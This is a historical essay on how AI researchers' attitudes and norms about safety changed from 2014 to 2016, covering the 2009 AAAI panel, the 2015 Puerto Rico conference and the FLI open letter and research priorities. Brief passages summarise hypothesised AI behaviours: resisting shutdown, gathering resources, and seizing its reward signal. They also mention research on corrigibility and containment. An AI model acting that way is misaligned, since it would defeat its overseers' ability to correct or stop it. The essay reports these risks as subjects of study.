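# How AI researchers' norms on safety and public benefit changed, 2014 to 2016

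## The AI research field before 2015, and what a community norm is

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been an academic field since the mid-1950s. For most of that time, its researchers left it to novelists, philosophers and a few futurists to ask what very capable machines might do to the world. Between 2014 and early 2017, many researchers took up the question themselves. They signed open letters on the safety of AI and its use in weapons, applied for grants to study how AI systems might go wrong, and in a few cases founded organisations that promised to develop the technology for everyone's benefit.

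"AI safety" in those years meant research on making AI systems behave as intended and not cause serious harm, but people disagreed about what the term covered. They argued most about long-term risk, meaning possible harm from future systems at least as capable as people, including the loss of human control over them.

Listing what researchers signed and founded is easier than establishing whether they had changed their minds or had only become more willing to say in front of colleagues what some of them already thought.

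### Norms, attitudes, rules and habits

A community norm is a rule that members of a group follow partly because they believe that others follow it and expect them to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to conform to a norm only if they believe that others in the group will conform and that those others think people ought to.

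An attitude is what an individual believes or favours, regardless of what colleagues expect. A formal rule has an author, a text and fixed penalties. Norms are vaguer and often unspoken, as Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*. People enforce them with gossip, ridicule, ostracism or damage to the offender's reputation. A habit does not depend on other people. Most people would keep brushing their teeth in the morning even if they learned that their neighbours had stopped.

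A scientist who posts the data behind a paper online is obeying a formal rule if the journal requires it, and acting on an attitude if she does it because she thinks sharing is good for science. She is following a norm if she posts the data because people in her field do so and would think less of her if she didn't. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (Ferguson, Littman and colleagues, 2023) separately measured attitudes, behaviour and beliefs about colleagues among economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists. Of the respondents, 88% supported posting data or code, and 52% had ever done it. They also guessed that their colleagues shared less, and approved of sharing less, than those colleagues reported. Part of the gap between guesses and reports may come from the sample, which leaned towards authors in leading journals.

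Psychologists call the extreme case pluralistic ignorance. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would be.

People's behaviour tends to follow what they think their group approves of more closely than it follows their own opinions. A norm can therefore change quickly, as the norm on smoking in public did, and may do so without many people changing their minds. For the same reason, a poll of AI researchers' private opinions cannot by itself show which norms the field has.

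### The AI winters and the fear of looking unserious

AI researchers had a particular reason to distrust talk about the distant future, because their predecessors had done a lot of it and the field had suffered as a result. In 1966 a memo from the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the impression that a summer's work could produce a good part of an artificial visual system, including the ability to recognise objects. Promises on this scale attracted money, which funders withdrew when the results fell short. People in the field call these collapses of funding and trust "AI winters". Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the usual count of two, one in the mid-1970s and one in the early 1990s, though other accounts start the second in the late 1980s.

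Galanos is doubtful about the whole notion. AI is a bundle of techniques, many of which went on improving through the supposed winters, and a seasonal metaphor suggests that the cold must return on schedule. That is a fair objection to the history. It matters less for the norm, which depended on what researchers remembered and feared. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes as one of the academics concerned: after the winters, he recalls, the community prized rigorous results today over predictions of tomorrow. At a meeting in 2017 a stranger sat down next to him and opened the conversation by asking when he thought the "intelligence explosion" would happen. He found this startlingly forward. (The statistician I. J. Good had described the idea in 1965: a machine cleverer than people could design a cleverer one still, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.)

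Researchers were not this cautious about all their claims. Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. Somewhat inflated promises about near-term applications were, it seems, a normal part of grant proposals, but researchers who claimed that machines would overtake humanity could be seen as cranks.

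### The outsiders

The people who discussed long-term risk worked mostly outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and theorist, had co-founded a small nonprofit in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. Its staff studied mathematically how a machine much more intelligent than its makers could have goals they would endorse. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute since its founding in 2005, with human extinction as one of its main subjects. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Nerlich (2023) notes in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British press coverage, that some tabloids nicknamed it the centre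 for "Terminator studies".

AI researchers had several reasons to ignore these arguments. They were abstract, came with no experiments, and concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. The people making them seldom published at the conferences where AI researchers made their careers. Most people also associated the subject with films. Some of these were good reasons to withhold belief, but none refuted the arguments, and before 2015 few people in the field had tried to.

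### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

One serious exception was a panel on "long-term AI futures" that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened in 2008. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, and he chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its brief included responding to concerns about the loss of human control. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, and nobody from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

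After some months of email and telephone calls, the panel met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, to discuss how to make that research safe. The chairs intended the parallel but saw limits to it. Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had faced a sudden and urgent development, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its researchers openly found a little disappointing.

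The panel's members doubted that an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control would occur. The subgroup that considered these long-term risks advised colleagues to tell the public how unlikely they were, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems. These included privacy, the transfer of control between people and machines, legal liability, and criminals who might one day use AI to write more sophisticated malware. In comments on the AI panel, Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, said scientists should engage the public early, before opposition hardened as it had over genetically modified food.

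In 2009 the panel recommended reassuring people, but it also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to reduce surprises. This proposal is close to what researchers later did under the name of AI safety. Some members also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate its likelihood.

Little came of the panel. It presented its findings in a one-hour session on 15 July at IJCAI (2009), the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the chairs published an interim report in August. AAAI's page on the panel carries that report and the conference slides, but no final report. The text was still called interim when it reappeared in a book as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, Selman later explained that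 the general sentiment had been that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. The panel also hadn't asked individual researchers to do anything definite. A researcher could read the interim report and conclude that eminent colleagues had looked into the matter and were on the whole not worried.

Early in 2014, Horvitz proposed to Stanford University a programme that would commission a study of AI and society every five years for a century. The university accepted in June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as a topic and asked what research would help to understand and address it. He nevertheless thought that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably do more harm than the things people worried about.

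### Deep learning, and one student's memory of it

Meanwhile, after earlier disappointments, the technology had begun to work well. In deep learning, a network of many layers of simple units learns from examples how to represent images, sounds or text. Programmers had previously worked out these representations by hand. The core ideas dated from the 1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition competition by a wide margin with a deep network called AlexNet. Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu began to spend on the field at an unprecedented scale.

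Selman thought the most important change was that machines were starting to see and hear. In much of the older work on planning and reasoning, researchers had simply assumed that perceptual information would be available. He described Stanley, the robot car from Thrun's team that crossed the desert in 2005, as more or less blind. With working perception, the older methods might become useful together. Five years after the panel, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, though he gave no count and said they had no consensus on what to do.

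David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, watched Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and concluded that superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field) might be only decades away. In 2013 he went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, one of the leaders of deep learning. He wanted to know what the experts thought about the danger of human extinction, but they had hardly considered it. Krueger remembers that when a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once superhuman AI arrived, he replied that it would probably "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were mad.

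The talk became more serious after Bostrom's book and the public warnings of 2014. Krueger remembers Bengio first responding that people had read too much science fiction. Early in 2015, an email thread on the subject in Bengio's group drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio soon came to think it reasonable for a few people to work on the problem while everyone else dealt with more pressing ones.

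Krueger has since told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his time in the field extinction was "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. That would be a norm in the strict sense, enforced by sanctions. But his own account of the early years fits at least as well with researchers staying quiet because they had never thought much about the subject. His labmates seem to have been more surprised than scandalised. Perhaps both explanations are true, with indifference first and hostility after the newspapers took an interest. All this is one man's memory of one laboratory and its surroundings, and he set much of it down more than a decade later, after spending the interval arguing with his colleagues about this very subject.

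### The warnings of 2013 and 2014

The outsiders' best recruit was Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. He began to speak publicly about the control of advanced AI in 2013, at a panel during that year's IJCAI. After that, nobody could fairly say that only philosophers and science-fiction readers were worried. According to Krueger, deep learning researchers instead dismissed Russell as belonging to "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that theirs was displacing.

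On 1 May 2014 Russell published an article in the British newspaper *The Independent* with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. In a passage that Nerlich quotes, they wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They also wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it, a distinction that others would often repeat.

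Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Its central argument is roughly that a machine as good as its designers at designing machines could improve itself, perhaps very fast. Its intelligence would not give it humane goals, since an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal. It would usually have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both help achieve nearly any goal. People would therefore need to work out how to control such a machine before it existed, and might get only one attempt. Each step of this argument can be challenged. For example, a critic can doubt that self-improvement would be fast, or that a real system would pursue a fixed goal so single-mindedly.

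Bostrom's book sold well for a dry work of philosophy, and newspapers passed on a simplified version. Many AI researchers were irritated. Krueger recalls them dismissing it as "philosophy", though he also thinks they engaged with the subject only because the publicity forced them to defend themselves. Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel, later complained that Bostrom's main evidence for when human-level AI might arrive was a set of opinion surveys. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, replied that the book owed its influence to the clarity of its explanation, which Etzioni had not addressed. That reply seems right, since doubts about the date do not weaken an argument about what would happen whenever human-level AI arrived, but they do bear on whether anyone should work on the problem now. Among philosophers, the subject had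 gained some standing by February 2015, when Müller (2016), in *New developments in the philosophy of AI*, wrote that the long-term risks "now appear to be a worthy concern".

Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla, drew a wider audience to the warnings in 2014. He tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Such remarks also confirmed what many researchers disliked about the topic.

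In 2014, Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded an organisation with a different approach, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in the Boston area. Its aim was to reduce catastrophic risks to humanity, above all from advanced AI. FLI had no standing among AI researchers and no research programme of its own, but its founders knew many people and used those connections to invite leading figures from universities and companies to a private conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015.

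## Safety as an acceptable subject: the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

A subject is legitimate in a research field when people can work on it without losing standing among their colleagues, even if those colleagues don't think the work is correct or important. Most astronomers explain the rotation of galaxies by dark matter, yet a few physicists have respectable careers developing rival theories of gravity. Similarly, a doctor can study a disease with forty known patients and keep her colleagues' respect, even though medicine has more urgent problems.

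Agreement about long-term risk from AI would have meant that researchers thought the danger was real, and priority would have meant that they thought it urgent enough to draw people and money away from other work. As Krueger remembers it, Bengio considered the subject legitimate in early 2015 but not a priority. A researcher who worried privately and kept quiet to protect her career agreed that the danger was real, but did not find the subject legitimate.

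FLI's first aim was legitimacy. *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) contains Tegmark's account of how the conference came about. He had often complained that people did not take AI safety seriously and that it needed to be more mainstream. Then he made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything he was not prepared to work on. Tegmark dates the resolution to 1 January 2015, but this cannot be right, because guests began arriving in San Juan for the conference on the afternoon of 2 January.

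### Three days in San Juan

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from the evening of Friday 2 January to lunch on Monday 5 January. The organisers' page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists the programme and an eleven-member scientific committee. Three members, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had founded DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Francesca Rossi was president of IJCAI, and Peter Norvig was director of research at Google and had written the standard textbook with Russell. The other members were Russell, the roboticist Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and Tegmark.

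An AI researcher who received an invitation would have recognised most of the names on it, none of which belonged to MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. The money came from outside the field. Tallinn paid for the conference, with support from FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which he had helped to found.

The organisers chose four themes: law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the long-term future. Each theme had one review talk on Saturday morning. Stuart Russell, whose textbook many of the guests taught from, introduced the long-term future. On Saturday afternoon, speakers including Andrew McAfee of MIT and Michael Osborne of Oxford spent three hours on economics, discussing how to gain from automation without too much damage to the labour market.

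Sunday morning covered only whether human-level AI would come, when, and by what technical route. A note in the programme postponed questions about ethics and whether machines would have goals until the four o'clock session on superintelligence, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Legg, Shanahan and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Monday morning covered law and ethics, including the worry that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no credit for the lives saved.

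The intelligence explosion thus took up three of the fifteen hours of scheduled sessions, plus Russell's talk. The programme gives no reason for this order, but the organisers may have wanted to make the subject easier to approach. A professor could truthfully tell her department that she was going to a conference on jobs, self-driving cars and liability. She would also have spent a day and a half with the other guests before Bostrom spoke, and on both afternoons the organisers had left more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and small discussions on the beach.

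The organisers also framed the two most different sessions in nearly the same way. For economics, they asked what people could do now to get the benefits and limit the harm. For the intelligence explosion, they asked what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion very improbable could still answer the second question. Tegmark wrote in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that he had wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, *Life 3.0*), meaning that people should stop bickering over how worried to be and agree on research they could start at once. He had made the same point in Tegmark (2015), *Let's Get Prepared!*, a short essay for the website Edge, where he said he was more interested in what people do about AI than in what they think about it.

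No press attended, and FLI applied what it called Chatham House rules. The usual Chatham House rule lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. FLI's version was stricter and required the speaker's permission to share any talk or remarks.

### How a closed meeting can change a norm

Suppose a researcher would gain *b* from raising the subject of long-term risk with a colleague, in intellectual interest or a clear conscience, and would lose *c* in standing if the colleague held it against her. If she puts the probability of that at *p*, she has reason to speak when *b* is greater than *p* × *c*. To take invented numbers, if *b* is 1 and *c* is 4, she keeps quiet as long as she thinks the probability is above one in four. After three days among colleagues who discuss the subject without embarrassment, her estimate might fall from a half to a tenth, and she would then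 speak. Her behaviour can therefore change without any change in her opinion about the danger.

For the estimate to fall, some of the guests must arrive with doubts or worries they have kept to themselves, and somebody, preferably somebody eminent, must voice them in a room where the remark will not end up in a newspaper. The other guests must hear it and see one another hearing it, because a norm depends on what people expect of each other. If Russell told each guest his worries separately, each might still suppose that everyone else thought him odd. That mistake is harder to make when he talks to the whole room and a discussion follows. The guests must then go home and talk a little more freely, and their students and co-authors must notice.

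Participants' accounts support only parts of this sequence. The organisers documented the protected setting and said its purpose was candour. Krueger's memories support the idea that researchers had worries they didn't voice, though he was not on the guest list and was describing Montreal. Nate Soares, a research fellow at MIRI, is the one good witness to participants discovering that others shared their worries. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalled getting off the plane ready for objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them.

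Soares was an outsider revising his opinion of AI researchers. The explanation depends on insiders having revised their opinions of one another, and a comparable account from one of them is hard to find. This is partly because FLI's secrecy rule, which made it safer for people to speak up, also removed the best evidence that anyone did. The claims that guests then spoke more freely at home, and that this affected people who had not attended, are inferences.

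Soares had expected objections to the claim that superintelligence is a serious risk. Instead he found agreement that "many challenges lie ahead", a much weaker claim that a researcher worried only about buggy self-driving cars could have agreed with. His recollection is therefore better evidence that people were willing to discuss the subject than that they accepted MIRI's view of it. He was also writing just before MIRI's summer fundraiser, in a post that called the conference the turning point for the field.

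The AAAI panel of 2009 was also a closed meeting of invited researchers, and its members came away knowing that most of their respected colleagues were not alarmed, so a closed meeting does not inherently favour the worried side. By 2015, both the people in the room and events outside it had changed. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the Cambridge centre and had been in San Juan, attributed the timing to rapid progress in image and speech recognition, robotics and autonomous vehicles, which had made distant effects on society suddenly seem pressing. Selman's impression that opinion was already shifting is consistent with this explanation. If they are right, researchers would have become somewhat readier to talk about safety without any conference, and FLI's contribution was to let some of them learn this about each other sooner.

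Alternatively, guests who thought the subject overblown may have kept that to themselves out of politeness to their hosts, and everyone may have left thinking they agreed more than they did. This would be pluralistic ignorance in reverse. It would weaken any claim about what the guests believed, but the norm could still have changed.

### Who came and who did not

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, a booklet of guests' biographies, has 77 entries. The caption to the group photograph names seven people the booklet omits, including the writer Sam Harris.

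The heads of two of the field's main scientific bodies attended, Rossi of IJCAI and Thomas Dietterich of AAAI. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had sat on the AAAI panel, also came, as did Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Google, counting DeepMind, sent eleven people, including DeepMind's three founders and Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who had helped to build AlexNet.

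About a quarter of the guests listed in the booklet belonged to FLI, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their presence was a bigger change from 2009 than that of any one professor. No one from such groups had served on the AAAI panel, but now one of the panel's two chairs appeared in the same session as Yudkowsky.

Hinton, Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng were absent. LeCun ran AI research at Facebook and Ng at Baidu, and the booklet lists nobody from either company. It does not show whether the four declined or were not invited, so their absence should not be read as a boycott. It also omits Horvitz and Norvig, who were on the organising committee. Still, deep learning was becoming the dominant approach in AI, and apart from Sutskever and the DeepMind group, its leading figures did not take part. LeCun did attend FLI's next big conference,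 at Asilomar in January 2017, where he had an exchange with the speakers on a technical safety panel, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

The gathering was also small. Krakovna (2015), one of FLI's founders, reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that almost 4,000 people attended NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at the end of 2015. The 77 guests in Puerto Rico equaled about 2% of that number, and many of them were economists, lawyers, philosophers or investors who would not have attended NIPS.

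Some of the guests were soon working together. By July 2015 Russell and Selman were research advisers to MIRI, an organisation with which few computer science professors would have wanted to be publicly associated a few years earlier. Musk helped to found OpenAI, a new AI laboratory, and recruited Sutskever to it (Mollman, 2023, *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*). OpenAI started in November 2015 and was publicly announced in December, according to its own timeline (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Christiano, who attended the San Juan conference as a doctoral student at Berkeley, was also at OpenAI by the time of FLI's 2017 conference. This does not prove that anyone made these plans in San Juan, since few people had these interests and many of them would have met anyway.

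In a quotation collected on Quotewise, Yudkowsky complains that a conference on what to do about the risk of AI disaster led to OpenAI, which he calls "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He does not name the conference, but he dates his disappointment to 2015, and Puerto Rico is the obvious candidate. He thought OpenAI's founders were trying to stop a secret elite from getting AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it. His complaint suggests that when a subject becomes respectable, newcomers may take it up and do things its early advocates consider harmful.

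### Whether attendance shows endorsement

Attendance is not evidence of agreement with Bostrom, because people had plenty of other reasons to accept the invitation. They could meet Musk and the founders of DeepMind, hear good economists, and spend a January weekend in the Caribbean. Google's party included its general counsel, a senior manager for public policy and the person in charge of communications for its research executives. These three were presumably there in part to find out what people were saying about a technology Google was spending heavily on. FLI's rule also kept outsiders from learning which guests had argued against Bostrom and which had agreed with him.

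Attendance is weak evidence that safety had become an acceptable subject. FLI's rule protected what people said, but FLI published their names, biographies and photograph. A researcher who expected any association with the topic to harm her had reason to stay at home if she knew her name would be published, but it is not certain that attendees knew this. Permission to post slides is better evidence, because each speaker could refuse. The programme had 17 talks, and FLI's page has slides for 13 of them. Hassabis and Musk are among the four speakers whose slides are missing, though they may not have used any. Mitchell, Sutton and Selman all let FLI, an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk, post their names and slides on its website.

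Most of the early published accounts come from people with something to gain. FLI organised the event and wrote it up. The Future of Humanity Institute was delighted to see its kind of research "brought to greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". Russell, Tegmark and the institute's own Daniel Dewey had written the first drafts of a list of research priorities and of an open letter that circulated at the conference (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). So at least some of the consensus that impressed Soares may have been guests accepting a text that the hosts and their allies had prepared. That is a normal way to run a meeting, but it makes the agreement look less spontaneous than he described.

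The hosts also helped shape how the public heard about the conference. On a radio programme in April, Russell, Horvitz and Tegmark, who had all been on the conference committee, stressed how much agreement there was about AI safety, as Galef (2015) noted approvingly in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*. FLI's own descriptions of the event are a smaller example. A few days afterwards, Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, wrote that it had gathered "many of the world's leading AI builders". The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) and the page with the programme omit "many of". Those words were needed for accuracy, because Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng did not attend.

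The organisers also drew on people they already knew. McAfee and Tallinn, who both gave talks in San Juan, had been on the panel at FLI's launch in May 2014 (Future of Life Institute, 2014). The organisers also invited Robin Hanson, an economist who had argued at length against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden intelligence explosion, but he sat on the economics panel, not the one on the intelligence explosion.

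All this makes the conference nearly useless as a sample of what AI researchers thought. It weakens the claim about legitimacy less, because a few people have far more influence than the rest over what is respectable. They edit journals, choose speakers, hire, and write references. If the president of AAAI and the founders of DeepMind would publicly spend a weekend on AI safety, a student who wanted to work on it had less to fear, even if most NIPS attendees still found the idea silly. By the same reasoning, the effect should have been strongest at DeepMind and in the older AI societies. It should have been weakest in university deep learning groups, such as Krueger's lab in Montreal, whose leaders had not attended and whose members had no particular reason to care that Dietterich had.

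The subject did not become a priority for many researchers, either. Some years later, Lex Fridman, who trained in machine learning, introduced the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark* by saying that much of the research community did not spend much time thinking deeply about existential risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh had not demanded that they do so. A month after the conference, he wrote that human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries, and that the work to start on now was making current systems understandable and controllable.

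Several thousand other researchers had not been in San Juan to see what the guests learned about each other. The guests would have to sign a public statement to change what those researchers expected of their colleagues.

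## "Robust and beneficial" as the aim of the field: the open letter of January 2015

Within a week of the guests leaving San Juan, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published a statement for them and anyone else to sign. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long and mostly mild. It describes how AI researchers had come to share methods with statisticians, control theorists and neuroscientists, and how programs had begun to recognise speech and classify images successfully. The signatories wrote that once such techniques make money, even a small improvement is worth large sums, which brings in more research. They recommended more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained by saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

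The signatories wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty. Their strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls", and they named no specific harm that AI might cause. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence, weapons or unemployment. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or avoid any line of research, and they made no commitments themselves. When a think tank later criticised people who worried about AI as Luddites, FLI replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation".

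The letter's signatories wrote that the field had so far focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". On this view, a researcher who speeds up a route-planning algorithm has done her job whether it guides an ambulance or a getaway car. The signatories also wanted research on AI's benefit to society, which they called a significant expansion of the field.

### Who signed, and when

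On 11 January the Cambridge centre, CSER, announced more than 70 signatures in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), about as many as the number of people who had been in San Juan. AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, reported nearly 7,000 when it printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in an issue dated 31 December 2015 in its online record. In 2026 the counter on FLI's page stood at 11,251, although a line further down still gave "over 8,000". By the counter's total, about three-fifths of the signatures came in the first year.

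FLI's page also lists 28 October 2015 as the publication date, but the letter must be older, because CSER reproduced its full text in January 2015. October may be when FLI moved the letter to a new page.

The totals are a poor guide to opinion among AI researchers because, according to the editor's note in *AI Magazine*, the signatories described themselves as journalists, artists, futurists, film-makers and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists. The early names matter more. *AI Magazine* printed them in order, and LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, none of whom had been in San Juan, came eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth. A student in Montreal who had no reason to follow the San Juan meeting could now see Bengio's name on the same list as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. Moshe Vardi and Dan Roth, who edited leading journals in computing and AI, also signed, and a young author might well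 care what they considered a proper subject. Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, were publicly scornful of the fears about AI, and neither is among the names that FLI and *AI Magazine* printed.

### The research priorities

People who signed the letter were also recommending, at least loosely, the attached list of research topics, which Russell, Tegmark and Dewey had drafted with help from many of the conference guests. The version of 23 January, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), opens with economics. It asks which jobs machines would take over and in what order, whether changes to schooling, tax or the minimum wage would help people who lost their jobs, and whether output per head would still be a sensible measure of prosperity. It also notes that the losses might fall along lines of race, class and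 gender, a subject that critics later accused the whole movement of neglecting.

The next questions concerned law and ethics. One was whether a self-driving car should accept a small probability of injuring someone to avoid a near-certain and large material cost. Others were what happens to privacy when software can interpret data from surveillance cameras and telephone lines, and whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a revised version of the document in *AI Magazine* under the same title, some months after FLI's separate open letter on such weapons. The revision also included the question of whether oppressors and terrorists would favour autonomous weapons.

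The computer science has four headings: verification, validity, security and control.

Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The drafters summarised it as the question "Did I build the system right?" Such a proof shows that "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Their example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Such proofs are harder for a robot, because nobody can list everything that may happen in a street, whereas seL4's developers could assume a fixed and known machine. They are harder still for a program that learns, because the known statistical guarantees mostly apply to simple settings and require enormous numbers of examples.

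Validity ("Did I build the right system?") concerns systems that are proven correct but still behave badly, either because the proof's assumptions are false in the real world or because the requirements were wrong. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Formal proof cannot catch this error because there is no mathematical definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

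Under security, the drafters wanted to stop outsiders from manipulating AI systems. They pointed to a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to design hardware and software together, with built-in rules to protect the computer's memory. These rules would make it harder to exploit flaws such as Heartbleed, a recently discovered bug in widely used internet software.

Control concerns what people can do after a system starts operating: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The practical example was a self-driving car returning control to its driver.

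The drafters then applied the same four headings to systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks. Engineers would want to verify a system that rewrites itself, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a formal system cannot straightforwardly prove the reliability of another as powerful as itself. A very capable system that learns from rewards might seize control of the reward signal and neglect the task. Engineers might need sealed containers for running systems they did not trust. Bostrom worried that a machine would try to stop people from switching it off, so the drafters wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people correct them or shut them down.

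A researcher who cared only about self-driving cars could thus work under the same headings as one who feared superintelligence. With the long-term half, Russell and colleagues also brought the outsiders' writing into the field's own journal, *AI Magazine*. Much of what they cited in that half came from Bostrom or from MIRI's technical reports, which few of the journal's readers would otherwise have seen.

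### The argument and its critics

The letter and the research priorities rest on a simple argument. AI is progressing, and its effects on society will grow. The more capable a system is, the more harm it can do by pursuing a badly specified goal. Useful research on this problem can start now, so the field should do it.

Hardly anyone denied that AI was progressing, but Brooks objected to what people inferred from the progress. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that deep learning might find a category in videos that corresponds to cats without the program knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He also noted that the Roomba, the floor-cleaning robot from his former company, did not know that people existed. He did not expect faster computers alone to supply the missing understanding. People had been flying winged machines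 for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and that took new mathematics. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), he added that "think" and "intelligence" are suitcase words, into which people pack many meanings, so even asking when machines will reach human level is treacherous.

Ng made a related point about translation in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015. He said that software had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it, and he inferred that people learn differently. Translation programs are now very good, but his inference still holds, because they too have processed vastly more text than any human translator has read. None of this contradicts the letter, whose signatories had claimed only that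 progress was steady and had listed particular tasks such as speech recognition.

The critics also agreed that AI's effects would grow. Ng thought machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he still expected job losses a year later. Brooks expected robots to become abundant in homes, shops and farms, and looked forward to it.

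The serious disagreement was about how AI could do harm. Brooks thought a malevolent AI would need intentions, dexterity and a deep understanding of people, all of them very far off. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer has no beliefs or desires and so cannot be malicious. LeCun, who signed the letter, has argued over the years that people evolved the urge to dominate one another, and that machines would lack it unless someone built it in. Etzioni, another signatory, complained in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), a month before the letter, that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought a program could be very clever without a will or goals of its own.

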